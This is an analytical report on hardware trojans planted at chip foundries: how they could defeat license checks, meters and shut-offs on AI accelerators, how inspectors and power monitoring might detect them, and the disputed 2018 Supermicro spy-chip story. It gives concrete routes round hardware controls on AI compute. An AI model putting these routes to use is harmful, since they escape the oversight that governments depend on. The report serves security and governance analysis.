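Some analog trojans can be triggered without running a program. *LATENT* (2025) discusses trojans in analog and mixed-signal circuits, which handle continuously varying voltages, and lists changes in voltage or temperature among the possible triggers. *SenTrojan* (2026) describes altered sensors that respond with hidden behavior when an attacker sends them a specially shaped physical signal from outside. The attacker needs no access to software or digital circuits. However, the sensor must remain accurate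 in normal use, and the trojan must fire reliably despite background noise and small differences between components.

*Digital-to-Analog Hardware Trojan Attacks* describes the reverse arrangement, in which the trigger is hidden in dense digital logic and the payload attacks an analog part of the chip. The payload reaches that part through the wiring engineers use to test it, and can degrade its performance or stop it from working. The researchers simulated the attack on a voltage regulator and measured it in hardware on a radio receiver. They think a foundry could carry it out. As with A2, the attacker would still have to understand the chip well enough to know what to connect.

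### Changing transistors without adding any

To make transistors, a foundry adds tiny amounts of other elements, called dopants, to the silicon. Some dopants supply negative charge carriers and others positive ones, and every transistor needs the right type in the right places. *Stealthy dopant-level hardware Trojans* (Becker, Regazzoni and colleagues, 2014) showed that swapping the type in parts of a few transistors can make a gate give the same output whatever its input. The chip keeps the same transistors and wires, so ordinary images of its layers match the layout. An earlier proposal had used dopants only to make a chip wear out sooner, and the attacker could not predict exactly when it would fail.

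Becker and colleagues first applied the method to a random-number generator based on one Intel used in its processors. Computers use such generators to create cryptographic keys, which are safe only if nobody can guess them. The generator produces 128-bit numbers, which have 2¹²⁸ possible values. The trojan holds most of the stored bits from which the generator computes its output constant and leaves only *n* free to vary. An attacker who knows the constant values has only 2ⁿ possibilities to try. When *n* is 32, that is about 4.3 billion, which a computer can search quickly.

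To anyone else, the numbers still look random. The generator encrypts its stored bits to produce each number, and changing even a few bits of the input gives a very different result. With *n* set to 32, the altered generator passed the standard statistical tests of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. Becker and colleagues explain that an attacker could choose frozen values that satisfy the generator's built-in self-test, because the test compares only a short checksum with the expected one.

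They also altered two gates in part of an encryption circuit designed to keep its power use from revealing the key. The changed gates drew extra current for certain data. In simulation, someone who knew about the change could recover the key from the power use, while the common attacks the researchers tried worked no better than before. But the simulation left out measurement noise and the activity of the rest of the chip, which would make the key harder to recover from a real chip.

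The researchers tested both trojans only in layouts and simulations, using a library of 45-nanometer cells. They argue that a foundry could make the trojans, since some companies already use similar dopant changes to stop competitors from copying their chips. That supports the claim that the changes are practical in general, but it doesn't show that they would work in the much smaller transistors of a current AI accelerator.

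The main limitation of dopant trojans is that they are hard to trigger on demand. A dopant change can only alter existing gates, and a few such changes are unlikely to turn those gates into a counter that could serve as a trigger. Most dopant trojans are therefore active whenever the chip is on, including during testing. Yang and colleagues describe a refinement called the parametric trojan, whose altered gates misbehave only when the supply voltage dips. This gives the attacker a crude trigger but requires control over the chip's power supply.

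### Digital trojans in finished layouts

Ordinary digital logic allows much more elaborate triggers. *An Automated Framework for Generating Stealthy Cell-Embedded Hardware Trojans* distinguishes combinational triggers, which respond when several signals have certain values at once, from sequential triggers, which respond to a series of events. An attacker with enough space on the chip can build either kind, or combine them. The earliest fabrication-time trojan that Yang and colleagues discuss added about 100 gates to an encryption circuit so that the circuit's power use would slowly reveal the key.

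An addition of that size has to fit between existing cells without slowing the chip down. Perez and Pagliarini (2021), of Tallinn University of Technology in Estonia, tested how hard this is in *Hardware Trojan Insertion in Finalized Layouts*. They used a feature of commercial design software, meant for late corrections, that adds cells and wires to a finished layout without moving the existing cells. *TroLLoc* notes that researchers had only recently shown that attackers could misuse this feature.

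The chip contained four encryption circuits. Two used AES, the most common standard cipher, and two used PRESENT, a cipher for very small devices. Perez and Pagliarini gave each circuit a trojan that leaks the key through a side channel, a physical quantity that reveals what a circuit is doing, in this case power use. When the encryption circuit becomes idle after a job, the trojan draws one of four small amounts of power, depending on the next two bits of the key. Someone measuring the chip's power supply can read the whole key this way.

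PRESENT is so compact that the trojan was large by comparison. In one version, working cells covered 70 percent of the circuit's area before the trojan was added and 82 percent afterwards. In the much larger AES circuits, the increase was between one and about three percentage points. All four circuits still met their speed targets, although the trojan in the faster PRESENT circuit used some of its safety margin. A foundry made the chips in 65-nanometer technology in March 2021. All 25 packaged samples performed their normal functions, and the key leaked from every sample the researchers tested.

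Producing the original layout took just over five hours of computer time, and adding all four trojans took an hour and eleven minutes. Six minutes of that went into inserting them, and most of the rest into analyzing the layout. Perez and Pagliarini say that the insertion time does not grow with the size of the chip, because the software makes only local changes. The analysis takes longer on a larger chip, but an attacker can shorten it by accepting rougher estimates, which may make the trojan easier to notice.

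These times exclude how long it takes to find the target, which the researchers could not estimate because it depends on the attacker's skill. The researchers assume the attacker can recognize an encryption circuit in a layout, which is plausible for AES because its circuits have a regular, well-known structure. An unusual circuit in a chip with billions of transistors could take far longer to find.

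The paper also assumes that one rogue employee is enough, since someone at the foundry has to process every customer's layout before production. A government would probably need more people if it acted through the company's management. But the experiment did not include the foundry's internal checks, so it cannot show whether a colleague would have noticed the new cells.

Other teams had already made trojans in silicon. *Side-Channel Trojan Insertion* (2021), which described the Estonian method before the chip existed, cites an earlier demonstration in wireless encryption chips. According to Perez and Pagliarini, the earlier silicon studies did not discuss how an attacker would get the trojan into a finished layout. Their own chip demonstrates that step, but its trojans have very simple triggers, which fire every time an encryption job ends rather than only after a rare event. Perez and Pagliarini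 say the method would work just as well for trojans that change what a chip does, though their chip contains none.

### Hiding from tests and hiding from inspection

Testers run a finished chip to look for wrong behavior, and inspectors open it to look for wrong circuits. Yang and colleagues argue that a trojan that is harder for one group to find is usually easier for the other. An elaborate trigger keeps the trojan inactive during testing but adds circuitry that an inspector could see. A trojan without a trigger can be much smaller, but it is active during testing.

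| | A2-type trojan | Dopant change | Digital trojan in a finished layout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added circuitry | About one standard cell, plus a small gate for the payload | None | 25 to about 100 gates in the examples above |
| Possible triggers | Rapid switching on one or more chosen wires | Usually none; in one variant, a dip in supply voltage | Almost any combination or sequence of digital signals |
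| Possible payloads | Forcing a stored bit, leaking data, causing a failure | Fixing or weakening existing gates | Any digital function that fits in the available space |
| What inspectors could see | One extra cell and its connections | No change in the wiring; altered dopants only with more difficult imaging | Many extra cells and wires |
| Main evidence | Processors made in 65 and 130 nanometers | Layouts and simulations at 45 nanometers | Encryption circuits made in 65 nanometers |

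Yang and colleagues accepted one visible cell because manufacturers test every chip, but detailed inspection is rare. An inspector has to strip a chip layer by layer and photograph it with an electron microscope, which is expensive and destroys the chip. A2's effects on power use and delay are also too small to distinguish from normal variation.

How easily an inspector could find the extra cell depends on whether they have the chip's layout file. Yang and colleagues say that even in electron microscope images, the cell would look almost identical to the roughly 100,000 other gates on their chip. An inspector with only images would therefore have to work out what each gate is for. With the layout file, the inspector only has to find a cell that the file does not contain, and Becker and colleagues say that comparing images with the layout usually reveals added wires and transistors very reliably.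 Under the untrusted-foundry model, the designer has that file, so A2's resemblance to an ordinary gate gives it much less protection. The comparison is harder on advanced chips. According to *TroLL* (2023), the smallest technology in which anyone had publicly demonstrated this kind of trojan detection was 20 nanometers, when the most advanced chips were already at 3.

Dopant changes can also be detected. In 2014, another team showed that removing further layers, down to the contacts between the wires and the transistors, reveals the altered connections. Yang and colleagues cite an estimate that this costs 16 times as much as stopping at the metal wiring. An inspector would need the more expensive procedure to rule out both A2 and dopant changes.

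The altered random-number generator has no trigger or added circuitry, yet it passes the tests because predictable numbers can look exactly like unpredictable ones. Few other payloads can pass without a trigger. If a chip has to follow a rule during testing and break it later, the trojan needs one. A dopant change can at best make the trojan respond to a drop in voltage, so an attacker who wants finer control has to add circuitry that an image might reveal.

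## How a planted circuit could defeat license enforcement on an AI chip

Testers can withhold a license from a new chip and check whether it stops working, so a trojan that defeats license enforcement must stay dormant until a trigger activates it. Its payload depends on which part of the license system the attacker wants to break.

In *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025), O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues divide licensing into licenses, meters and throttling actions, which slow or stop the chip. The chip's role can be divided into four functions that a trojan could compromise: checking the license, storing secrets and generating random numbers, counting time or use, and acting on the result.

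*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) outlines a design with all four. A small circuit called a security block generates a random number (a nonce). The chip's owner sends the nonce to the issuer, who signs a license valid only for that number. If the signature is valid, the block adds to its allowance, which falls by one with every operation it lets through. When the allowance reaches zero, the block stops doing a small task the chip needs to work, such as adding numbers or routing data. Petrie proposes putting thousands of these blocks in each accelerator, but nobody has built one yet.

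### What happens when each function fails

Checking a license's signature takes thousands of logic gates but produces a single yes or no, so a trojan can leave the calculation alone and change only the result. The chip then accepts an expired license, another chip's license or a string of zeros. Every chip made with the altered masks has this weakness, but each one enforces licensing normally until someone activates its trigger. Outsiders would see little evidence of the bypass. The issuer would notice that the owner had stopped requesting licenses, but that would also happen if the owner had switched the chips off.

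The second function matters less if the chip checks licenses with a public key, because the chip holds no secret that would help anyone forge a license. But Petrie suggests adding some blocks that share a secret key with the issuer, in case quantum computers break the public-key signatures. A trojan that leaked such a key would let the owner write licenses that look genuine to everyone. The leak would unlock only one block if each block has its own key, but it would unlock every chip if all chips share a key.

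The closest published analogue to a license bypass is an attack in *TAAL* (Jain, Zhou and Guin, 2019) that leaks a shared key. It targets logic locking, in which a designer adds gates that spoil a chip's results unless the right key is in its memory. Logic locking is meant to stop a foundry from making extra chips and selling them. In the attack, the foundry adds a trojan that waits for a rare combination of signals and then sends the key to the chip's outputs. Because all chips of one design use the same key, the foundry needs only one activated chip to unlock the rest. In the simplest version, the foundry only has to follow the wires from the memory that holds the key and doesn't need to understand the lock. *TAAL* assesses the attack on benchmark circuits, not on manufactured chips or AI hardware.

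Random numbers, called nonces, stop an owner from reusing an old license. Petrie's nonces have 128 bits, so untampered blocks will practically never produce the same one twice. If a foundry weakened the generator as Becker and colleagues did, only about 4.3 billion nonces would be possible. A cluster of 10,000 chips with 1,000 blocks each, renewing twice a day, would receive 20 million licenses a day. If each license specifies only the nonce and not the chip, the owner could save them all and, after about seven months, would have licenses for most of the nonces that any block could produce.

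However, the issuer sees the nonces too. In this example, more than 46,000 pairs would match on the first day, when none should. With 2ⁿ possible nonces, repeats start to appear after roughly 2^(n/2) licenses, while the owner needs about 2ⁿ licenses for a useful collection. An issuer that keeps records would therefore notice the weakness long before the owner could exploit it, unless the generators worked properly until a trigger fired.

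The third function is the meter. O'Gara and colleagues list many things it could count, including arithmetic operations, data sent to memory, energy and clock cycles (the regular beats that pace a chip's work). If a trojan freezes the meter, the latest license never runs out. If it makes the meter miss every second count, a thirty-day allowance lasts sixty days. Again, every chip made from the same masks would have the fault. An issuer might notice that a busy cluster was renewing too rarely, but the owner could hide this by renewing on schedule and saving the unused allowance. Several meters that count different things would make the trojan harder to build, because it would have to slow them all by the same proportion.

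If a license limits time instead of use, a trojan could slow or stop the clock. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) proposes a separate processor that would check whether an accelerator follows agreed rules and would ideally have access to a reliable clock. That processor could be its own chiplet or part of another die, and the choice determines which fabrication plant could alter it.

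Finally, a trojan can disable the shut-off. The chip still rejects the bad license and its meter reads zero, but the chip keeps running at full speed. It may even send a signed message correctly reporting that it has no license. An outsider could detect the contradiction by comparing that report with the chip's power use. The shut-off is vulnerable because a single stored bit may pass it the result of the license check, and A2 showed that a trojan with a one-cell trigger can force a stored bit to a chosen value.

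A designer could add another circuit to the same die to check for such contradictions, but the foundry would make that circuit too. *BARE-AI* (2026), which proposes on-chip monitors against attacks that flip bits in AI hardware, acknowledges that a trojan inserted during design or fabrication could bypass any monitor on the die.

### Why more signatures do not help

A chip might require approval from three of five parties. When it receives a license signed by parties A, B and C, it checks each signature against its stored public keys, counts three valid ones and sets a stored bit to 1. The shut-off circuit reads only that bit. If C refuses to sign the next license, the chip counts two valid signatures, sets the bit to 0 and slows down.

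Suppose the foundry has altered the chip and the trigger has fired. The payload holds the bit at 1, so the chip runs even if it counts only two signatures, or none. Requiring five approvals out of five would only change the number the chip compares its count to, and the result of that comparison no longer determines whether the chip runs. Splitting one private key into shares among the parties wouldn't help either, because the chip would check a single joint signature and store the result in the same kind of bit.

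Requiring more signers for a license does not reduce the risk from a trojan. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a hostile state has a 10 percent chance of stealing or coercing any one party's signature, independently of the others, and a 5 percent chance of having a working trojan in the chips. With a single issuer, the state has about a 14.5 percent chance of being able to run its chips without proper permission. Requiring signatures from any three of five parties reduces this to 5.8 percent. Requiring all five reduces it to 5.0 percent, which is the chance of a working trojan alone.

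M-of-n authorization protects against misuse of signing power, but not against a chip that ignores signatures. Petrie treats these threats separately. He recommends a quorum of signers to protect against theft of signing keys, and recommends auditing the final design and taking apart a sample of finished chips to detect a backdoor added during manufacture. Involving several parties would help against altered chips only if circuits from different makers each checked the license.

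### A hidden shutdown

A foundry could also plant the opposite payload, which stops a chip that has a valid license. *SenTrojan* notes that researchers studied kill switches in untrusted military chips well before anyone proposed AI chip licensing. A hidden shutdown would give the state that hosts the foundry leverage over every other owner of the chips. That state could stop licensed chips without the two additional refusals it would need to block a license under a 3-of-5 rule.

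Petrie's design makes it harder to run a chip without a license, because an attacker has to defeat most or all of its security blocks. But it may also make it easier to stop a licensed chip. Each block performs a task whose failure spoils the whole computation, so breaking one could be enough. Petrie includes protection against this kind of abuse among his security goals.

Rival states could try to protect themselves by building the safeguards for each other's chips. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, think this might work for the sealed enclosure around a chip. They reject the idea for the processor that enforces the rules, because one bloc could build flaws into the license mechanism and use them to restrict the other bloc's chips.

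Triggering the trojan is harder for the attacker in this case because the chips' owner will not help. An attacker could rent time on a cloud provider's chips and run a trigger program, but this would activate the trojan only on the rented chips. The attacker could also use a particular license message as the trigger, because every chip has to read licenses that come from outside, even in a data center with no internet connection.

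Sabotage can work without a trigger. *Attacking AI Accelerators by Leveraging Arithmetic Properties of Addition* (2026) considers a foundry, or an outside supplier of design blocks, that makes an accelerator's multiply-and-add circuits wear out early. The chip passes its final tests but later starts making errors. Yang and colleagues note that if a foundry instead changes its manufacturing process so that whole chips fail early, a defender would have to destroy and measure many chips to prove it. Owners might blame poor quality. But early wear gives the state little leverage, because the state cannot choose when the chips fail or spare a buyer who gives in to its demands.

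A shutdown on command would be a more useful threat, though the owner would notice it at once. The host state could blame a missing license or a flaw in the security blocks. That excuse would be weak if the chips stopped while they still had plenty of licensed allowance left, and the owner would have good reason to send them to a laboratory. The state could probably use the shutdown only once before customers began to leave its foundry.

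### From research chips to AI accelerators

No one appears to have publicly demonstrated a trojan that defeats license enforcement on an AI accelerator. This is unsurprising, since such enforcement is still only a proposal.

The published trojans for AI hardware do not attack license checks. In *Evil from Within* (2023), a trojan in a commercial machine-learning accelerator changed a few of the numbers in a model for recognizing traffic signs. The paper reports that the trojan made the circuit only 0.24 percent larger and did not slow it down. *FINN-Tro* (2026) inserted a trojan while software was converting a trained model into a circuit design. On a small development board, the trojan made the model less accurate, with little effect on speed. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (2025) lists corrupted models, backdoors and stolen information as possible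 results of trojans in GPUs and similar chips, but does not list license bypass.

The case for a license bypass therefore depends on results from simpler chips, some of which apply to AI chips better than others. The A2 trojan worked on a 65-nanometer chip, but an attacker would have to redesign its trigger for a current accelerator because the transistors leak current differently.

An accelerator is so large, however, that the attacker may not need an analog trigger to save space. At Petrie's rate of four transistors per gate, a 100-gate digital trojan has about 400 transistors, or one for every 200 million of the 80 billion in Nvidia's H100. Digital logic also follows the same rules whatever the size of its transistors. Perez and Pagliarini's method of adding ordinary cells to a finished layout therefore probably transfers better than A2 to chips with smaller transistors, although they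 too used 65-nanometer technology.

Accelerator companies keep their designs confidential, which helps the defender. A foundry would have to find the license circuit among billions of transistors without the public documentation that the Michigan team had.

But the license circuits may be less secret than the rest of the chip. Governments that rely on them will want to see how they work, and Aarne and Petrie favor open designs that experts from many countries can review. Such a review could expose a backdoor in the design, but the foundry would also learn what to look for. Thousands of copies of a known circuit would be easier to recognize in a layout than one unfamiliar circuit.

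A chip's size can also make trojans harder to find. Popryho, Pal and Partin-Vaisband (2025), in *Automated Hardware Trojan Insertion in Industrial-Scale Designs*, note that public test circuits for trojan detection are much smaller than commercial chips, which may have millions of connections. They wrote software that adds trojan-like patterns to large designs, and the leading machine-learning detectors they tried failed to find them. These detectors examine design files, so they could not catch a change made by the foundry. Still, their failure suggests that results from small circuits, including those that favor the attacker, may not hold for large chips.

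The biggest difference may be that the A2 trojan had to change only one bit. A designer who expects trojans would not let one bit decide whether a chip runs. Petrie estimates that a security block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would take up about half a percent of an H100. To disable the blocks in a finished chip, an owner would have to make thousands of microscopic edits without damaging nearby logic, then repeat the work on each additional chip.

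This would be much easier for a foundry, which could change the masks once and every chip made from them would have the change. If the layout contains thousands of identical blocks, the foundry could also repeat one alteration across all of them. Petrie suggests mixing several kinds of block and laying out the same design in different ways, so that the foundry would have to work out a separate change for each version.

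Altering many blocks would also make the tampering easier to find. An inspector who examines a random 1 percent of the chip's area has about a 1 percent chance of seeing a single trojan. If the foundry has altered 10,000 blocks spread evenly over the chip, that 1 percent contains about a hundred of them.

A cooperative owner removes several of the obstacles that academic trojans faced. The owner can run the trigger program on every chip as often as necessary, and also controls the power supply and cooling. This makes it practical to use a trojan that responds to a dip in voltage, or one that activates only when the chip is cold, which Yang and colleagues' measurements suggest is possible.

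The owner can tolerate failures too. A spy with one target needs the trojan to work in that particular chip, but if it fails in 30 percent of a 10,000-chip cluster, the owner can still use the other 7,000. Security cameras would not help much. Scher and Thiergart suggest using them to support licenses added to existing chips through firmware, because they consider such licenses very unlikely to withstand a state on their own. Cameras could record someone opening a server, but the trojan would already be inside the chip on delivery.

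On this evidence, a foundry with a willing customer could plausibly bypass a single license circuit on the main die, if it worked out which signal to change. It is much less clear that the foundry could do the same to thousands of varied blocks without leaving traces an inspector could find.

### Using altered chips at scale

The number of altered chips an attacker needs depends on the goal. Aarne and Petrie point out that copying a powerful model out of a protected system might take only one compromised device. A few would be enough to break rules on how people deploy or adapt a finished model, and getting around rules on developing new models would take many more. Baker and colleagues define large-scale use as thousands of AI chips running for several months.

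The altered chips have to reach the state that wants them. If the trojan is in the normal masks, any order will contain it, but every other customer will also receive altered chips and might find it. If the foundry alters only part of its production, fewer chips could reveal the trojan, but someone has to direct the altered ones to the state. Aarne and Petrie propose making this difficult by assigning finished devices to customers at random. If one chip in ten had the trojan, a state that wanted 10,000 altered chips would then have to buy about 100,000.

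Inspectors would also examine a random sample of devices, such as one in a thousand. The chance that the sample includes at least one of *N* altered devices is 1 − 0.999ᴺ, which is 63 percent for 1,000 altered devices and more than 99.99 percent for 10,000. These are the chances of detection only if the inspectors would recognize the trojan in a chip they examined.

Once the owner fires the trigger, the cluster leaves other traces, including its power use. Ten thousand H100s can draw about 7 megawatts at full load, not counting cooling and other equipment, and that figure should drop sharply after their licenses lapse. The owner might attribute continued high power use to licensed chips in the same building. To test such a claim, Baker and colleagues propose comparing data center sensor readings with what the declared work should require. If the chips were secretly doing extra work, the declared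 work would seem too slow or use too much power. The method still has unsolved technical problems, and the state would have to allow the sensors to be installed.

The owner could instead move the chips to a secret site, but they would then be missing from their registered location. Baker and colleagues propose checking the locations and owners of randomly chosen chips from manufacture until destruction. Aarne and Petrie expect intelligence agencies to search satellite images for unexplained new buildings and to watch industrial sites that someone could convert into data centers. If the altered chips stayed at their registered location, counting chips would not expose them, so the evidence would have to come from power measurements or from people who worked at the site.

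These traces matter most to a state that wants to hide what it is doing. O'Gara and colleagues distinguish covert attackers, who will spend a lot but want to avoid being caught, from open attackers, who do not care if they are caught. A government that had publicly left the agreement could run the cluster openly. Inspectors and power meters could then only confirm what was already known, and the license check would be the only safeguard still able to stop the chips.

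## The disputed Supermicro reports and known cases of state tampering

The most famous public claim that a state tampered with computer hardware during manufacture is about circuit boards, not the silicon inside a chip. In October 2018, "The Big Hack", by Jordan Robertson and Michael Riley in Bloomberg Businessweek, reported that Chinese agents had planted tiny spy chips on server boards sold by Supermicro, a Californian company. The companies at the center of the story denied it, and nobody appears to have shown one of the chips publicly since.

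### The 2018 report

In a passage quoted by SiliconANGLE (2018), Bloomberg described a microchip "not much bigger than a grain of rice" that was not in the boards' original design. According to Hackaday's *Malicious Component Found on Server Motherboards Supplied to Numerous Companies* (2018), it sat among the signal conditioning components, small parts that clean up electrical signals. A server board has so many tiny parts that one more is very hard to spot.

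According to Gizmodo Australia, Bloomberg's sources said that factories in China had added the chip, and investigators blamed agents working for the People's Liberation Army. The chip supposedly carried code that made a server accept software changes and connect to outside computers, according to Fox News' *DHS backs Apple, Amazon denial of China 'spy' chips report* (2018). Bloomberg did not accuse Supermicro of taking part.

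Bloomberg reported that the victims were almost 30 companies, including Apple and Amazon, and some government agencies. It traced the discovery to 2015, when Amazon was considering buying Elemental Technologies, a video-processing company that used Supermicro servers. According to the story, a security contractor in Canada found the chip while checking those servers, and Amazon then told the FBI. The story said Apple also found such chips.

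Amazon's cloud division replied on the day of publication in AWS's *Setting the Record Straight on Bloomberg BusinessWeek’s Erroneous Article*, and Apple (2018) issued an equally detailed statement. Both addressed specific claims:

| Bloomberg's claim | The company's reply |
|---|---|
| Outside testers found the chip in Elemental's servers | Amazon commissioned only one outside report, which identified no altered chips or hardware |
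| Amazon found more chips in a Beijing data center and sold the equipment to get rid of them | Amazon found none in any data center; new Chinese rules required the transfer to a partner that already owned and ran the site |
| Apple found chips in 2015 and reported them to the FBI | Apple never found any and never contacted the FBI about such an incident |
| Data from Topsy, a company Apple had bought, was on about 7,000 Supermicro servers | It was on about 2,000, and none of them held a malicious chip |

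Apple guessed that Bloomberg's sources had confused the story with a 2016 incident in which Apple found an infected driver (a program that operates a piece of hardware) on one Supermicro server in a lab. Apple had concluded that the infection was accidental. Supermicro (2018) said that it had never found a malicious chip, that no customer had told it of one, and that no government agency had contacted it about the allegations.

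### How much the denials and the audit are worth

A secrecy order is one reason a company might hide the discovery of such a chip, but Apple said it was under no gag order. According to CRN's *AWS CEO Jassy*, Apple also repeated its denial in letters to the House and Senate commerce committees, and knowingly lying to Congress is a crime. Apple and Amazon could have declined to comment, but they made detailed statements that a single leaked document could have disproved.

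Government agencies were more cautious at first. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said it had "no reason to doubt" the companies' assessments, and the US Department of Homeland Security used the same phrase a day later, according to CyberScoop's *DHS, Apple push back on Bloomberg supply chain story*. That wording leaves open whether either agency had looked into the claims. The US department went further when Senator Charles Grassley later asked whether it stood by its denial. It answered that it had no evidence to support the claims, according to its *Krebs Responses to Questions for the Record*.

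Supermicro then hired an investigations firm. In a letter to customers that December, Supermicro (2018) reported that the firm had tested a representative sample of boards and found no malicious hardware. The sample included the type of board pictured in the article, boards bought by companies the article named, and newer ones. *Super Micro says review found no malicious chips in motherboards* (Menn, 2018) cites a person familiar with the work, who identified the firm as Nardello & Co. and said it also examined software and design files and found no unauthorized components or outgoing signals.

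The audit is useful evidence against widespread tampering but weaker evidence against a targeted operation. Supermicro paid for it, and its letter gives no sample size. If one board in a hundred had an implant, a random sample of 50 would include no altered boards about 60 percent of the time.

Bloomberg stood by the story. It told Gizmodo Australia that the investigation had taken more than a year and over 100 interviews, and that 17 sources, including government officials and company insiders, had confirmed parts of the story. According to Business Insider (2018), Bloomberg declined to comment when the audit letter came out. It had said earlier that its reporters and editors "thoroughly vet every story".

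Bloomberg had seventeen sources, but all of them were anonymous, and outsiders had no document or photograph to check. Other reporting did not supply the missing evidence. Brian Krebs had heard similar allegations about Supermicro earlier in 2018 and "tried mightily to verify them" without success, though he cautioned that one reporter's failure to verify a story is little indication of whether it is true (Krebs on Security, 2018). Joe FitzPatrick, a hardware security specialist whom Bloomberg quoted by name, later said that the reported attack looked uncomfortably like hypothetical ones he had described to Bloomberg's reporter.

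### The 2021 follow-up

In February 2021, the same two journalists published "The Long Hack", which placed the 2018 story in a longer series of events. Pixel Envy's *Supermicro Redux* quotes the article's three main incidents. In 2010, the Defense Department found thousands of its servers sending military network data to China because of code hidden in their startup chips. In 2014, Intel discovered that Chinese hackers had entered its network through a server that downloaded malicious software from a supplier's update site. In 2015, the FBI warned several companies about an extra chip in one manufacturer's servers.

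Only the FBI's warning concerns an added component. The Intel incident was a software attack. Bloomberg described the Defense Department incident as involving altered code in chips that belonged on the board, but Data Center Dynamics' *Years later, Bloomberg doubles down on disputed Supermicro supply chain hack story* summarizes it as "secret chips". This slip suggests how a few retellings could turn an account of tampered firmware into one of tampered hardware. Some skeptics suspect that this happened to the whole story, but nobody has shown that it did.

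The follow-up also reported that the FBI began monitoring a small group of Supermicro workers around 2012, using warrants under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act. Five former officials described the warrants. US agencies reportedly kept Supermicro servers away from classified networks but left many in place elsewhere to avoid alerting China before they understood what the hackers wanted.

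A few sources now gave their names. Mike Quinn, a former Cisco and Microsoft executive, said that Air Force officials had briefed him about a chip "blended into the trace on a multilayered board", or hidden along one of the board's internal wires. He did not claim to have seen the chip. Commenters on Schneier on Security's *Chinese Supply-Chain Attack on Computer Systems* (2021) objected that a working chip has to connect to more than one wire, and that burying it in the board would disturb the fast signals there.

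Supermicro (2021) called the article "a mishmash of disparate and inaccurate allegations" and said that several of the agencies supposedly investigating it still bought its products. It also quoted the National Security Agency (NSA), which had told Bloomberg it could not confirm that the incident occurred. However, Supermicro disclosed in 2019 that intruders had been in its network at various times between 2011 and 2018 (Prucková, *SuperMicro supply chain breach (since 2010)*). The company says these intrusions did not affect its products.

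Hackett (2021), in *Bloomberg's 'big hack' sequel only raises more questions*, notes that Bloomberg neither tried to support its earlier claims about Apple and Amazon nor retracted them. He also asks why no spy chip had turned up in public in the two years after the first story. As of late 2026, there appears to be no published specimen, X-ray image or forensic report of one.

The follow-up changed one prominent skeptic's mind. Bruce Schneier, the security expert who writes Schneier on Security, had not believed the story in 2018, partly because he expected a photograph of the chip to have appeared. In 2021 he wrote, "I seem to have been wrong." He added in a comment that he knew independently that the Defense Department considered the threat real and was paying for research on it. This is evidence that officials worry about implants, but they would have good reason to worry even if no one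 had planted one at Supermicro.

Later works can make the story look better confirmed than it is. Prucková's entry in a cyber law reference work from a NATO-accredited research center has a title that treats the breach as fact, but nearly all its details of the attack come from Bloomberg's two articles. Judging by the public evidence, American officials probably investigated something connected with Supermicro, but that evidence does not establish that anyone added a chip to a board.

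### What researchers have built

Experts who doubted the story often accepted that the attack could work. Server boards usually have a baseboard management controller (BMC), a small separate computer that lets administrators restart and repair the machine remotely. Anyone who controls the BMC therefore has great power over the server. The BMC reads its firmware from a memory chip at startup. Nicholas Weaver, a researcher at the International Computer Science Institute in Berkeley, pointed out in 2018 that a rogue chip would need only two connections to replace some of the firmware as the BMC loads it.

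In December 2018, the security researcher Trammell Hudson presented a prototype hardware implant at the Chaos Communication Congress, a hackers' conference in Germany. It altered the data passing from the memory chip to the baseboard management controller (BMC) on a Supermicro board, so that the BMC ran his commands. The prototype was much bigger than a grain of rice because he used a general-purpose programmable chip, but its logic was simple enough to fit in a far smaller one.

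Monta Elkins, a security engineer, did something similar in 2019 to a Cisco firewall, a device that filters network traffic. He soldered a cheap, off-the-shelf chip about 5 millimeters across onto the firewall's board. When the firewall started up, the chip imitated an administrator and created a new account that gave Elkins access. He did the work at home with tools and parts that cost less than $200.

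Both demonstrations show that a board implant does not require a state's resources. They do not show that a factory could add one during production without its quality checks detecting it, or that anyone did so at Supermicro. Both men said they were not trying to vindicate Bloomberg. In a comment posted under his name in 2021, Weaver still called the attack plausible but said he would not believe Bloomberg's reporting until other outlets confirmed it.

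Schneier's other reason for doubt in 2018 was that attackers have easier and less obvious ways to add a backdoor. Since then, researchers have reported several flaws in the way Supermicro's BMCs check new firmware, including two that the security firm Binarly described in 2025. An attacker with administrator access to the BMC could use these flaws to install altered firmware that would survive a reinstallation of the server's operating system. This would require no soldering and leave no extra part for an inspector to find.

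### An extra part on a board and a change inside a die

An attacker can add an implant to a circuit board with ordinary electronics tools at the assembly plant, in a warehouse or after delivery, and can target a single server. Changing a die requires the layout file and control of the foundry's masks.

However, the implant, like a trojan in an interposer, can alter only signals outside the die. It therefore threatens license enforcement mainly where the designer has put part of the enforcement mechanism elsewhere on the board.

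An added part is also easier to see. An inspector can look directly at a suspect part, compare the board with its parts list or with a board from another factory, and X-ray the inner layers without damaging the board. Supermicro says it inspects boards optically, electrically and by eye, tests every layer, and gives no single employee or contractor unrestricted access to the complete design. These checks can still miss an implant. Krebs on Security points out that a board can hold hundreds of chips and only one has to be malicious, and Bloomberg reported in 2018 that no commercially viable method of finding such implants had emerged.

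A recovered implant makes good evidence. Investigators can photograph it in place, remove it, read any code it stores and pass it to a second laboratory. Its materials and markings might identify its maker. An altered die is much weaker evidence for outsiders, because only people with the confidential layout file can confirm the tampering from images of the circuits. The chip's designer has that file but would have commercial reasons not to disclose the tampering.

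Nobody has publicly produced a Supermicro board with an implant, and this counts heavily against the original story. If implants had reached almost 30 companies, technicians, resellers and recyclers would have handled many of the boards, and any one of those boards could have settled the dispute. A similar lack of altered dies would be weaker evidence against tampering at fabrication, because hardly anybody looks inside chips.

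### Tampering that states did carry out

Three operations with much better documentation show how states have actually tampered with equipment. None of them needed a foundry.

Crypto AG, a Swiss company, sold encryption machines to more than 120 countries. In 1970 the CIA and West Germany's foreign intelligence service, the BND, secretly bought it through a foundation in Liechtenstein. American and German codebreakers introduced weaknesses at the design stage, arranging for many of the machines to use encryption methods whose output looked random but followed patterns they could break. The factory then built the machines as designed. Most employees did not know who owned the company, and when some engineers noticed weaknesses and proposed stronger methods, managers stopped them.

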